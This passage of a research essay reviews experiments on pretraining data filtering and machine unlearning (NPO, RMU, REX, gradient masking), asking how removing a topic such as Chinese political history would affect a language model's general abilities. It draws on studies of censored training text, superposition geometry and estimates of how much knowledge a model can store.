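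Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaced it with other text so that the filtered and unfiltered models had the same number of training examples. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on MMLU, prose and code did not fall significantly, and mathematics results were noisy.

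This is weaker evidence that filtering leaves other capabilities intact, because two thirds of the measured knowledge survived. Chen and colleagues do not report the share of text they removed or the exact size of the model. They found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target.

They also found that a classifier can do well in a test and badly in practice. Their most accurate classifier on sample documents was a large model with written instructions. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filter did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons at all. A likely reason is that a language model had written the sample documents, which differed from real web pages. A developer who tests a political filter on invented examples could make the same mistake.

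### Removing words instead of documents

Much overblocking happens because filters discard whole documents over a few sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in an educational web corpus, but only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

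They removed tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still sees the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the second method, a blank marker replaces the words, so the model never sees them. Either way, the model still trains on the rest of the document, such as every paragraph in a city's history except the one on the plague.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less harm to knowledge of biology than filtering documents. Token filtering also removed medical knowledge more thoroughly. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

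The filtered models scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. On multiple-choice exams in other subjects, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford also tried removing different amounts of text, up to half of all tokens. The most aggressive filters made models worse at everything, although larger models were better at learning the permitted subjects from what was left.

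In free-text answers about how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food, while a model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist made a similar error. Missing text is therefore enough to make a model confidently invent answers, even without training to deceive, but this does not prove that missing text caused the error about Liu.

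Filtering also affected how well the models learned to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained them to decline health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and rarely refused anything else. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A developer who filters whole documents and then trains the model to refuse may therefore get a model that refuses harmless requests, a problem that knowledge tests could fail to detect.

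### Why political history is a harder case

These experiments suggest that removing one narrow, technical subject is unlikely to damage a whole model. Political history is broader, and the words that identify it are less technical. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term on their list only if weapons-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers. "Phlebovirus" can pass such a test, but "Taiwan" would fail a political version of it because people also write about Taiwan's computer chips, typhoons and baseball teams. A provider that puts such a word on its list must either accept far more overblocking or use a classifier to judge from context what a page is about.

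In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford, the harm fell mainly on the subjects closest to the one filtered out. Few subjects are as close to medicine as biology is, whereas the Cultural Revolution is part of the history of Chinese schools, courts, farming, literature and family life, and of thousands of biographies. If the same pattern holds, filtering out political history would leave mathematics and programming almost unaffected but do noticeable harm in the humanities and social sciences. The conditional position predicts this, but it is an extrapolation from other subjects.

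The amount of text also matters. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues could make up for the text they removed because English text is plentiful. A developer who wants a model to write good Chinese has less text to draw on, and has to repeat documents or use text in other languages. Neither experiment measured how training on less text affects a model's capabilities.

Political suppression aims both to keep a model from learning about certain events and to make it speak of the government in an approved way, and filtering may achieve only the first. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered harmful text and rewrote some of it in a safer context. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models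 from that project with further training, the models were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered ones. On this view, a filter could remove the death toll of a massacre but not a tendency to criticise those responsible, which a model can pick up from writing about any government.

China's two refusal tests also give developers a reason not to filter too much, because a model has to tell forbidden political questions from similar permitted ones to pass both. Rathi and Radford found that their small token-filtered models were about as good as an unfiltered model at telling medical text from other text, but much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that had read almost nothing about Chinese politics might likewise recognise the subject but be unable to tell a forbidden question from a permitted one.

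### Text that is censored at the source

Developers in every country also train on text that governments censored before anyone collected it. Deleting pages changes the balance of what remains as well as the amount. Suppose 100 web pages discuss an event, and 20 of them give the official account. If censors delete 70 of the other 80, the official account rises from a fifth of the pages to two thirds, even if nobody writes any new propaganda.

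In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, Ahmed and Knockel (2024) searched Common Crawl, a collection of more than 250 billion web pages that many developers use. They looked for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found pages from all but one. This shows that Common Crawl contains text from these sites, but not how much it contains or how much any model learned from it.

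They also asked chatbots the same questions in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, and in traditional characters, which people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use. Answers in simplified characters tended to skip over human rights abuses and territorial disputes, while answers in traditional characters were more critical. Both scripts represent the same language, so translation differences are unlikely to explain the gap. But the comparison was exploratory, and people in Taiwan would probably write differently about Beijing even if China censored nothing.

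In the larger study that followed, Ahmed and colleagues built a classifier that could tell censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. They found signs of censorship bias in every model they evaluated. At that accuracy, the classifier will often misjudge individual answers, so its results are more reliable when averaged over many.

The most direct evidence that such text changes a model comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper that counted state-coordinated documents in the CulturaX corpus. Osmonbekov reported that the researchers further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. They chose this model because its original training data contained little or no such material. After only 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable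 to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000, it described China as democratic, where the original had called it an autocracy.

Commercial models have probably learned from the same kind of text. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3% to almost 10% of the time. The pattern also extends beyond China. In a test with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues point out that this last result is a correlation, which is why they ran the training experiment.

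State news changed Llama 2 easily, but O'Brien and colleagues had little success with false biology papers. They had a language model rewrite thousands of papers to make them wrong, then trained their filtered models on the results. The false papers did little to suppress knowledge of weapons, and often raised the models' scores on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the errors were too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief, and that the papers helped the models guess better on multiple-choice questions. State media may be more effective because they repeat one consistent account. It may also be easier to change a model's opinion of a government than its knowledge of a virus.

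All these studies of censored text measure political slant, and the filtering experiments that measured general ability removed other subjects. A direct test would measure how removing political text affects general ability. Researchers could pretrain one model on an ordinary Chinese corpus, a second on the same corpus with text on forbidden political subjects removed, and a third with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed instead. Comparing the last two on mathematics, law and history would separate the effect of losing political text from the effect of losing text in general. At a modest scale, the test would not be prohibitively expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

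## The cost of unlearning a topic

Unlearning is meant to remove a subject from a finished model with a small amount of further training, whereas a developer who filters the training data has to decide what to exclude before pretraining begins. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on text about that subject. Retraining it from scratch without that text would achieve this, but retraining a commercial-size model for every unwanted subject costs far too much.

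### Forgetting and retaining

The developer prepares two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set stands in for everything it should keep. Most methods then minimise a combined loss:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and L_retain rises if the model changes or gets worse on the retain set. If α is zero, nothing in the objective protects the rest of the model. If α is very large, almost any change to the weights increases the total loss, so the model keeps both its general ability and its knowledge of the unwanted subject. Between these extremes, raising α generally reduces both the damage to the rest of the model and the amount it forgets.

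A small measured loss in capability means little unless we also know how much the model forgot. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares unlearning methods only after each has lowered the model's score to about 39 or 40% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so some of the knowledge probably survives even then.

### Gradient ascent and a gentler alternative

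The simplest forget loss runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally raises the probability π that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers it by minimising:

L_forget = E[ log π(y|x) ]

This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The push on the model's score for the correct word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. In ordinary training, the push fades as the model learns, from 0.99 when p is 1% to 0.01 when p is 99%. Gradient ascent reverses this push, so it is strongest when the model has already forgotten the word. Every further step then changes weights that the model uses for other tasks.

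Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of unlearning by gradient ascent alone "catastrophic collapse". The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. It briefly resembled a model never trained on the forget set, but the resemblance soon disappeared, because such a model can still write coherent sentences.

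Their alternative borrows from preference training and treats each passage in the forget set as an answer that someone has rejected. With π₀ for the original model's probability, the loss is:

L_forget = (2/β) E[ log( 1 + (π/π₀)^β ) ]

Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight w, where r = π/π₀:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r and w are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. If β is 1, w has shrunk to about 0.02 by the time the probability is a hundredth of its original value, and training hardly lowers it any further. With a smaller β, training keeps lowering the probability for longer, and as β approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss moves a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does, though it can still damage the model.

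### Tests on invented authors and real news

They tested the method on *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, it takes little compute to make a comparison model that was never trained on the forgotten ones. "Forget quality" measures how closely the unlearned model matches this comparison model. "Model utility" combines the unlearned model's scores on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and facts about the world.

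None of the unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues first tried was effective. Zhang and colleagues found that existing methods struggled to forget 10% of the data, while their own method, combined with a retain loss, gave reasonable results when forgetting 50% or more. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), models trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss still lost a lot of utility on the same benchmark, but replacing the ascent term preserved most of it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that, after unlearning with several methods, models answered questions about the forgotten authors mostly with nonsense.

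Unlearning methods that do less damage to a model's general abilities are often less effective at making it forget the target topic. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) tested models on seven benchmarks of language, common sense and science. Gradient ascent was effective at making models forget the target concept, but it significantly lowered their scores. In-context unlearning, which works through the prompt without changing the weights, barely changed the scores but failed to suppress many details of the concept.

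*MUSE* (2024) uses real news articles and books, which are closer to political material than invented biographies. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists MUSE's six criteria. The model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about its contents or reveal that the text was in its training data, and it should still perform well on the retain set. The method should also work for larger forget sets and successive unlearning requests.

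A political censor would make repeated removal requests, because the list of forbidden subjects keeps growing. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared removing several sets of data in sequence with removing each from a fresh copy of the model. For the same amount of forgetting, removing them in sequence did more damage, and the damage grew with each round. The paper's explanation is that each round also weakens knowledge that a later round will target, so the later round applies full-strength training to knowledge the model has already partly forgotten and goes further than needed.

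The benchmarks may make unlearning look more effective and less damaging than it is. *Position* (2024) made simple, harmless changes to several popular ones. In some cases the "forgotten" information was still accessible, and in others the model had lost far more of the information it was meant to keep than the original test indicated. The tests were least reliable when the information to be forgotten and the information to be kept depended on each other, even loosely. Invented authors, unlike real political events, have few connections to anything else a model has learned, so results from invented authors probably underestimate the damage from removing a real event.

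### Misdirecting the model's activations

The best-known work on removing a whole field of real knowledge is by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that could help someone carry out an attack. Alongside it they introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which acts on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. Its loss is:

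L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c u‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activations at one chosen layer, h₀(x) is the original model's activations at that layer, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations in that direction. On text about the target subject, the first term replaces useful activations with meaningless ones. The second term keeps the activations as they were on all other text. An earlier version pushed the activations towards those of a model told that it was a novice. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction after finding that the direction made no difference and that the method worked by making the activations larger.

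RMU was used on three models to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. The last five rows give scores for MMLU as a whole and for four of its subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Dangerous cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
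| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Unlearning lowers the overall MMLU score by one or two points. In virology, two of the three models fell to the level of guessing, although the MMLU questions on it are introductory and harmless. Virology and computer security make up only 266 of the exam's roughly 14,000 questions, but they account for nearly half of Zephyr's total loss if every question counts equally. Scores fell much less in college biology and computer science, which are less closely related to the targeted topics. The other methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr lowered its MMLU score more and removed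 less of its dangerous knowledge. One of them cut the MMLU score to 44.7% and left the model with 59.5% on dangerous biology.

The choice of retain set helps explain the damage to neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing to protect those fields, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the target taught the model what it was supposed to forget. This problem would be harder for a political censor, since any good retain set on modern Chinese history would repeatedly mention the forbidden events.

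Li and colleagues also removed three ordinary subjects from Zephyr, using textbooks as the forget sets. The law experiment is the closest to a test on politics. Accuracy on international and professional law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, as intended, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Accuracy on the whole exam fell from 58.6% to 54.5%. Much of that drop was intended, since the two law subjects supply about 12% of the questions.

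Removing economics did more damage to less closely related subjects. Scores on the two target subjects fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, but these subjects make up less than 5% of the exam, so they explain at most about 1.5 points of the 3.6-point drop in the overall score. The other two points or so came from subjects that the model should have kept. Econometrics, the most closely related of these, fell only 4.4 points on 114 questions and contributed almost nothing to the overall drop. Removing physics lowered the overall score by 1.5 points. Li and colleagues had picked all three subjects because they were relatively separate from the rest of the exam, and political history is probably less so.

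### When the knowledge comes back

RMU lowers the overall exam score only slightly, but that is less impressive if the knowledge it was meant to remove is still in the model. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of models treated with an earlier version of their method, and the classifiers could extract almost nothing about the target subjects. But when they trained such a model further on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. Both results make sense if the facts are mostly in layers that the method doesn't change. It changes only three layers, fairly early in the network, so later layers may keep their knowledge but receive a signal they cannot use until a little more training repairs it.

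Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested this on three current open-weight models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. They applied nine unlearning methods to the models, then fine-tuned the results on ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed. They also tested their own method, REX, which relies on these models' design. Parts of each model consist of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

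REX adds eight new experts to each of these layers. It trains only the new experts on text about the target subject, while training the original experts on general text without the new ones. The researchers then delete the new experts and clean up what remains with a light round of RMU. The table shows the biology results on Qwen3.5 as percentages of correct answers. "NPO" is the method of Zhang and colleagues, and "PDU" is another recent method.

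| Method | Dangerous biology, after unlearning | Dangerous biology, after fine-tuning | MMLU, after unlearning | MMLU, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| PDU | 47.8 | 81.8 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| NPO | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| REX | 32.4 | 42.8 | 77.2 | 78.7 |

RMU left the MMLU score unchanged, but most of the targeted knowledge returned after fine-tuning on unrelated material, so RMU had suppressed it rather than removed it. With PDU, the lost general ability and the dangerous knowledge came back together. REX removed the knowledge far more durably, but left the model 3.5 points behind the untreated one on MMLU. A small drop in MMLU can therefore be a sign that the removal was shallow. But NPO removed very little of the target knowledge despite lowering the score by five points, so a large drop doesn't prove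 that the removal was deep.

Jin and colleagues describe the loss from REX as less than three points, but that counts only the deletion of the new experts. Adding them, retraining and cleaning up had already lowered the score by 2.3 points. Across the three models, 57 to 75% of the MMLU loss from removing biology fell in ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions. Scores on the remaining subjects fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Some of that drop may come from the extensive retraining, which can't be ruled out because no comparison model went through the same process with a harmless target.

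Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered the MMLU score less. After fine-tuning, the REX version of Qwen3.5 scored 27.3% on the dangerous questions, close to guessing, and was only 0.9 points behind the untreated model on MMLU. MMLU has many questions on health and few on computer security, which probably explains part of the difference.

Because MMLU is multiple-choice, it can also miss serious damage. Jin and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working. Before any fine-tuning, removing cybersecurity from Qwen3.5 with RMU lowered its MMLU score by 0.6 points and its GSM8K score by 8.9 points. Gradient ascent with a retain loss did far more damage, lowering MMLU from 82.4% to 78.6% and GSM8K from 85.8% to zero. The model could still answer most multiple-choice questions but could no longer work through mathematics problems in writing.

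### Confining a topic during pretraining

REX has to move knowledge that is already spread through the model. Another approach is to choose where knowledge of a subject will be stored before the model learns it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which weights each piece of text can update. If text on a subject updates only one region of the network, the developer can delete that region after training.

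The method does not require developers to label all the relevant text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a small model. That dimension also came to represent related words such as "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although nobody had assigned them to it. This effect, which they call absorption, would help a developer who could label only some of the text about an event, but it can also capture words outside the target, as it did with "Oregon" and "Texas". Confining a few political terms might likewise capture related terms that the developer wanted to keep.

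Their method also worsened performance on text it was not meant to affect. In a model trained on children's stories, they confined what it learned from stories about forests to one region of the model, and performance on all other stories worsened in proportion to the amount of text confined. In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, they did the same for 20 terms related to virology. Deleting that region at first raised the model's prediction error by 1.94 on general text, compared with 1.69 on the target text. After a short repair, the error was only 0.03 above its starting point on general text but still 0.18 above on the target text, even though the model had by then been retrained on two examples of the target text.

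Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) developed an improved version, selective gradient masking, at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of the weights in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only those weights. The researchers switched the biology weights off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the biology weights to zero.

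To express the damage in a meaningful unit, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve of prediction error against computing power C:

Error = a × C^(−b)

They used this curve to find how much computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same error. A penalty of 5% means that model could do as well with 5% less computing power. The table compares their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

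| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on culture, geography and history because they spent more of their training on those subjects. Selective gradient masking reduced performance slightly on those subjects and much more in fields close to biology. Its removal of biology was also harder to reverse than RMU's. When Shilov and colleagues trained the models on biology again, the RMU model caught up with an ordinary model after 50 steps. The masked model needed 350 steps, as did the strictly filtered one, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' argument that filtering is a durable safeguard.

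These models are very small by current standards, and prediction error is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In tests on still smaller models, less of the unlabelled target text leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew, which suggests that larger models might leak less. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to several subjects, giving each its own set of small removable modules. Switching different modules on or off in one model gave results close to those of five separate models trained on filtered data. A company could in principle use this design to train a model once, then sell one version in mainland China and another abroad.

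### Political and historical knowledge

No published experiment appears to have made a model unlearn a political or historical subject and then measured its general capability. *RWKU* (2024) tests the removal of real-world knowledge and argues that researchers should also check whether unlearning makes a model less truthful, but its purpose is privacy and safety. The company Hirundo has used unlearning to remove political censorship from models rather than to suppress political content.

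Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide is the result of unlearning law, which suggests a small loss on the whole exam and a severe one in closely related subjects. RMU could also affect harmless requests, because it disrupts the model's activations whenever the text resembles the forget set, regardless of what the user wants done with it. If the forget set were about Tibet, the method might also disrupt a request to translate a Tibetan recipe or fix a Tibetan charity's website. Scores in virology and computer security fell in much the same way, while the average score barely changed.

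## Why a topic may be hard to separate from the rest of a model

Unlearning with RMU barely changed a model's average score but sharply lowered its scores in subjects close to the target, such as virology. This is possibly because a network represents related subjects in overlapping ways, so an edit aimed at one also changes the others. This idea, combined with some geometry, gives a rough estimate of how much damage to expect.

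### Features as directions

A layer's activations form a list of d numbers, which is also an arrow in a space with d dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that networks represent features as directions in this space. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning Taiwan. When several features are present, their arrows add up:

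h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Here h is the list of activations, w₁ is the direction of the first feature, and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present.

A layer with d dimensions can have at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another. If each feature had one of these directions to itself, a developer could delete one feature without changing the others, but a layer with 4,096 dimensions could then represent only 4,096 features. Language models seem to need far more, since they can answer questions about people who probably appear less than once in a million tokens of text.

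Elhage and colleagues describe superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, any feature that points partly the same way looks slightly active too. A network can tolerate this if most features are absent from most inputs, since overlapping features then rarely appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap. A single protest or dissident rarely comes up in a worldwide corpus, so the features that represent it probably overlap with others.

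Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. When five features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When five equally important features were each active only 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. They write that in such a network "one can't simply remove a direction".

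### What removing a direction costs

Let u be the direction that a developer wants to remove, with length 1. The simplest edit subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along u:

h′ = h − (h·u) u

Here h·u is the dot product of the two lists. Now take a feature that the developer wants to keep, whose direction v also has length 1. Let c be the cosine of the angle between u and v, which equals u·v. The edit turns v into v − cu, whose squared length is:

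‖v − cu‖² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

The kept feature therefore loses c² of its squared length, which is 1% if c is 0.1 and 25% if c is 0.5. In the pentagon, removing one feature removes about 10% of the squared length of each of its two neighbours. The two features on the far side each lose 65%, because they point almost the opposite way and so lie mostly along the same line.

Real models have so many dimensions that two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. On average, a random arrow of length 1 has an equal share of its squared length, 1/d, along each of d perpendicular axes. Removing k perpendicular directions therefore costs a random feature:

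Expected loss = k / d

Many models with seven or eight billion parameters have 4,096 dimensions. Removing one direction from such a model removes about 0.02% of a random feature's squared length, and removing 400 removes about 10%. These figures are consistent with *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which puts the typical overlap between feature directions at √(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is a cosine of about 0.016.

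A subject such as the Tiananmen protests involves many people, places, dates and slogans, so suppressing it would probably require removing many directions. Removing one direction would do almost no harm to unrelated abilities, but small overlaps with several directions add up. A feature with a cosine of 0.1 to each of 25 perpendicular directions loses 25% of its squared length if a developer removes them all.

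Overlaps in real models can also be much larger than chance would produce. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) took three directions in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that correspond to evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, and compared each with 131,072 features that their own method had found in the model. The closest features had cosines of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26, whereas the best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07. Jiralerspong and Bricken call their values low because they wanted to show that the three directions did not duplicate known features. Removing the closest feature would still reduce each direction's squared length by between 7% and 14%.

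These percentages measure lost signal, which may not reduce accuracy. If a later layer only detects whether a feature is present, a signal at 90% of its original strength may work just as well. A little further training can also repair some of the damage.

### Why related subjects overlap more

Related features may not overlap, because interference does the most harm between features that are active together, and keeping them apart reduces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this by making some of their artificial features always appear together. When the network had enough room, it put these features at right angles. With less room it placed them close together, and with less still it merged them into one direction.

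Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, ran a similar test on real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, then trained small networks to compress and reconstruct these records. In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common penalty that keeps weights small.

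The clusters form because interference between related words can be useful. A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so a network reconstructs "Christmas" better if "December" partly activates it. Sharing directions also requires smaller weights. Prieto and colleagues point out that earlier research had found similar clusters in real language models, which suggests that related political subjects overlap too. But their experiment covered only single words, and historical knowledge may be organised differently.

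When a network relies on this kind of sharing, removing a direction does more damage to text that involves both subjects. Suppose a passage activates the removed feature u and the kept feature v, each with strength 1, and the cosine between them is c. The signal along v is 1 + c before the edit and 1 − c² after it. It falls by a share c, compared with c² when the passage activates only v. At a cosine of 0.1, that is a loss of 10% instead of 1%. A question about Chinese trade unions that mentions Tiananmen could therefore suffer more than one that does not. If the extra signal from u was only noise to the model, losing it would do no harm.

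Because of superposition, removing one topic could also damage unrelated ones. In the toy networks, features that never appeared together tended to share space, sometimes by pointing in opposite directions along one line. Removing that line would delete both features. Text about a banned protest seldom mentions knitting, so in principle the two could share a line, and an edit aimed at the protest could make the model less accurate about knitting. Elhage and colleagues consider these geometric patterns among their results least certain to hold in real models, and with thousands of dimensions there is little need for features to be exact opposites.

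Fine-tuning and unlearning mostly change weights rather than activations, but similar interference can occur in weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe "weight superposition", which they consider a central obstacle to understanding how a whole model works.

### How much room political facts take up

Knowledge also takes up some of a model's limited storage capacity. If a model is close to that limit, removing political facts might even improve it by making room for other things, though measurements of how much a model can store suggest that the gain would be tiny.

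Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how much they learned in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely answers. Models of many sizes and several designs stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined.

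Suppose that a censor wants to remove a million facts of 50 bits each:

1,000,000 × 50 bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter = 25 million parameters

That is about 0.4% of the seven-billion-parameter model. Fifty bits is a generous allowance for one fact. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calculates that the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, because roughly 500 years are plausible. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives a figure of 47.6 bits for a whole synthetic biography, excluding the name, so the calculation covers about a million short biographies.

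It also assumes that the facts are independent of one another, that the model has learned them thoroughly, and that real text behaves like invented biographies. A model is unlikely to have learned obscure events thoroughly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that facts seen only 100 times in training took up twice as much space as thoroughly learned ones, with the model storing one bit per parameter.

Later studies have revised the estimate in different directions. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small networks to memorise random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". Counting every parameter, the larger networks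 stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. The capacity seems far larger when measured by the number of dimensions a network needed, which grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each person or place also had its own row in a table of word vectors, and this table made up 99% of the parameters in the largest test.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for a million 50-bit facts | Share of a seven-billion-parameter model |
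|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 25 million | 0.36% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 50 million | 0.71% |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 14 million | 0.20% |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04 to 2.19 | 23 to 25 million | 0.33 to 0.35% |

There is also a floor that no design can beat. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves it by counting. If a model has W parameters of b bits each, it has at most 2^(bW) different settings. If each of F facts can have any of V answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and the model needs a separate setting for each. It follows that:

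W ≥ F log₂(V) / b

Storing a million 50-bit facts in 16-bit parameters takes at least about three million parameters. Every estimate from this minimum to the highest figure in the table is less than 1% of the model. Removing the facts would therefore free almost no space, and any harm from removing them must come from overlap with other knowledge.

A developer could not cut out the 0.4% as a separate block. Allen-Zhu and Li stored each parameter in only eight bits and found no loss of knowledge, so the models were using at least a quarter of their theoretical maximum capacity. They infer that knowledge is packed compactly across all the layers.

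Facts that depend on one another may be even harder to separate. In some of Basareh and colleagues' datasets, one fact implied another. If Ann is Bob's sibling, for instance, then Bob is Ann's. In all but the smallest datasets, networks needed fewer dimensions for these facts than for the same number of random ones, so they had used the connections. Political history has many such connections. For example, the date of a crackdown limits who was in office at the time and who could have lost a post over it. If a model stores linked facts compactly, it may be impossible to remove one without damaging the others, although Basareh and colleagues did not test deletion.

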